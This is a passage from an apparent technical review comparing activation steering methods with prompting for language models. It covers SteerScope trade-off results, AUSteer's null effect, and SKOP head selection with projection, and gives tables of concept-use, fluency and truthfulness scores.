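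Weighting all eleven measures equally is only one option, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, more than 99.8% of cases on each model had no rival that beat the prompt on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

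Most of the curves appear only as plots, but Yang and colleagues give exact figures for some measures. These are changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B-it on 50 concepts in English. The combined score is the harmonic mean of concept use, relevance and fluency:

| Method | Gain in concept use | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
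| Simple fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

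A-PSR has the best combined score, ahead of both prompts. Its stronger effect raises the harmonic mean, which leaves out most of the side effects that SteerScope measures. A paper that reported only this score could fairly say that steering beat prompting.

Methods that learn the edit generally had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from averages or take it from a sparse autoencoder. HyperSteer, for example, trains a second network to produce the vector from a description of the target. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it gives feedback on the replies, whereas averaging does not directly limit how the edit changes the text. The linear probe's result fits this explanation. The probe is trained only to tell two groups of activations apart, and its direction had about half the effect of difference-in-means.

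Tests in English can understate side effects. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-it instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect. For difference-in-means, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61, although the gain in concept use stayed the same. For prompting, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.20.

The results cover two sizes of one model family. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one, so it may not suit every method. The task was to produce content about a concept, which is different from giving a model a sense of humour or making it stand by its answers.

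### Where single dimensions failed

Of the 23 methods, only AUSteer selects single dimensions, and it did no better than a random vector. It changed concept use by −0.008 on Gemma-2-2B-it and −0.009 on Gemma-2-9B-it. Difference-in-means raised concept use by 0.314 and 0.457 on the same models.

AUSteer had no effect on the target behavior here, so its few side effects are no advantage over leaving the model unsteered. This result isn't evidence that narrow edits have a poor trade-off, but it does show that AUSteer's good results on short-answer tests don't automatically carry over to open-ended text.

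This result may be partly due to the number of dimensions steered. Yang and colleagues always steered ten, whereas Feng and colleagues tuned the number for each task and sometimes used 100. A concept such as baseball may need many dimensions, like humour in the earlier example, which lay across 100. Steering strength is a less likely explanation, since the search covered values from 1 to 200.

None of the 23 methods steered selected attention heads. The appendix lists ITI and SADI, but Yang and colleagues didn't evaluate them. SteerScope therefore can't show whether a good head edit would have beaten the prompt.

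### Is prompting enough?

Bas and Novak (2025) also found much higher coherence under prompting than under steering, with mean scores of about 88 and 49.3. The results varied greatly between kinds of behaviour, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular one.

The usual argument for steering is that an operator can raise its strength, α, a little at a time, while a prompt has no direct equivalent. A high α may also produce effects that a prompt can't. Results on Gemma-2-2B-it support this, with A-PSR raising concept use by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for the tailored prompt and 0.77 for the simple one.

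On the larger model, the simple prompt had a slightly stronger effect than A-PSR, but many replies drifted off the subject because the prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. A-PSR had nearly the same effect and reduced relevance less than half as much, though it also reduced fluency somewhat. Steering may therefore be better when an operator wants a very strong effect, and prompting when a moderate effect is enough.

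Gurgurov and colleagues found steering more competitive with prompting. With one target at a time, their gates beat prompting on seven of nine models and came within two points on the other two. For a language and a behaviour together, jointly trained gates averaged 82.5 and prompting averaged 72.4. Separately trained gates did worse than prompting on the same pairs, so the advantage came from joint training. These results don't contradict SteerScope, because the score Gurgurov and colleagues used covers only the target and the relevance of the reply, and A-PSR also beat prompting on a similarly narrow score. Prompts may also be weak at combining several instructions.

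### Combining these methods with narrow edits

Most of these methods can be combined with narrowing the site. Choosing heads determines where the vector is added, projection and COAST change its direction, and gates change its strength. A gate could use a head's output as easily as the whole stream, and COAST could use a direction built from a few selected heads. But the studies of COAST and gates include no results for selected heads.

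SKOP comes closest to a test of the combination. Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for truthfulness at a fixed strength and changed both the heads and the vector. "Riskiest" means the 20% of heads where the vector most disturbs attention to focus tokens. The last column averages common sense and arithmetic:

| Heads steered | Vector | TruthfulQA | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.1 | 72.9 |
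| All | Original | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Riskiest 20% | Original | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Riskiest 20% | Projected | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Other 80% | Original | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All | Projected in the riskiest 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Projection clearly helps a narrow edit. When only the riskiest heads were steered, it recovered 23 points on the other tasks and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1 point. Shorter vectors alone don't explain the benefit. When Luo and colleagues steered all heads but shortened the vectors in the riskiest ones to their projected length, without changing direction, accuracy on the other tasks was only 36.4.

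Narrowing the projected edit from all heads to the riskiest 20% lowered TruthfulQA by 10.6 points and raised scores on the other tasks by 4.3. Both edits used the same strength, so this doesn't show which does less damage at equal truthfulness. The narrow edit also used the heads most likely to cause damage, which is a poor choice for limiting side effects.

In the table, steering all but the riskiest 20% of heads gave 56.6 on the other tasks, and adding projected vectors to those 20% raised this to 62.6. This is odd, because the extra steering would have to repair some of the damage for the effect to be real. The difference may be due to chance, since the arithmetic test had only 100 questions.

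Luo and colleagues also compared the riskiest heads with the heads whose activations best separate truthful answers from false ones. Steering the riskiest heads affected truthfulness more but also did more damage to other tasks. If this holds elsewhere, choosing heads only for their effect on the target could select the ones that cause the most harm, which are also the heads where projection is most useful.

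These edits all act on queries, before a head computes its attention. Izawa and colleagues steered the outputs of their style heads. This leaves attention in that layer unchanged, so SKOP in its present form has nothing to correct there. COAST or a gate would be easier to add to edits like theirs. Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering already combines COAST with another kind of narrowing, by steering only one or a few tokens.
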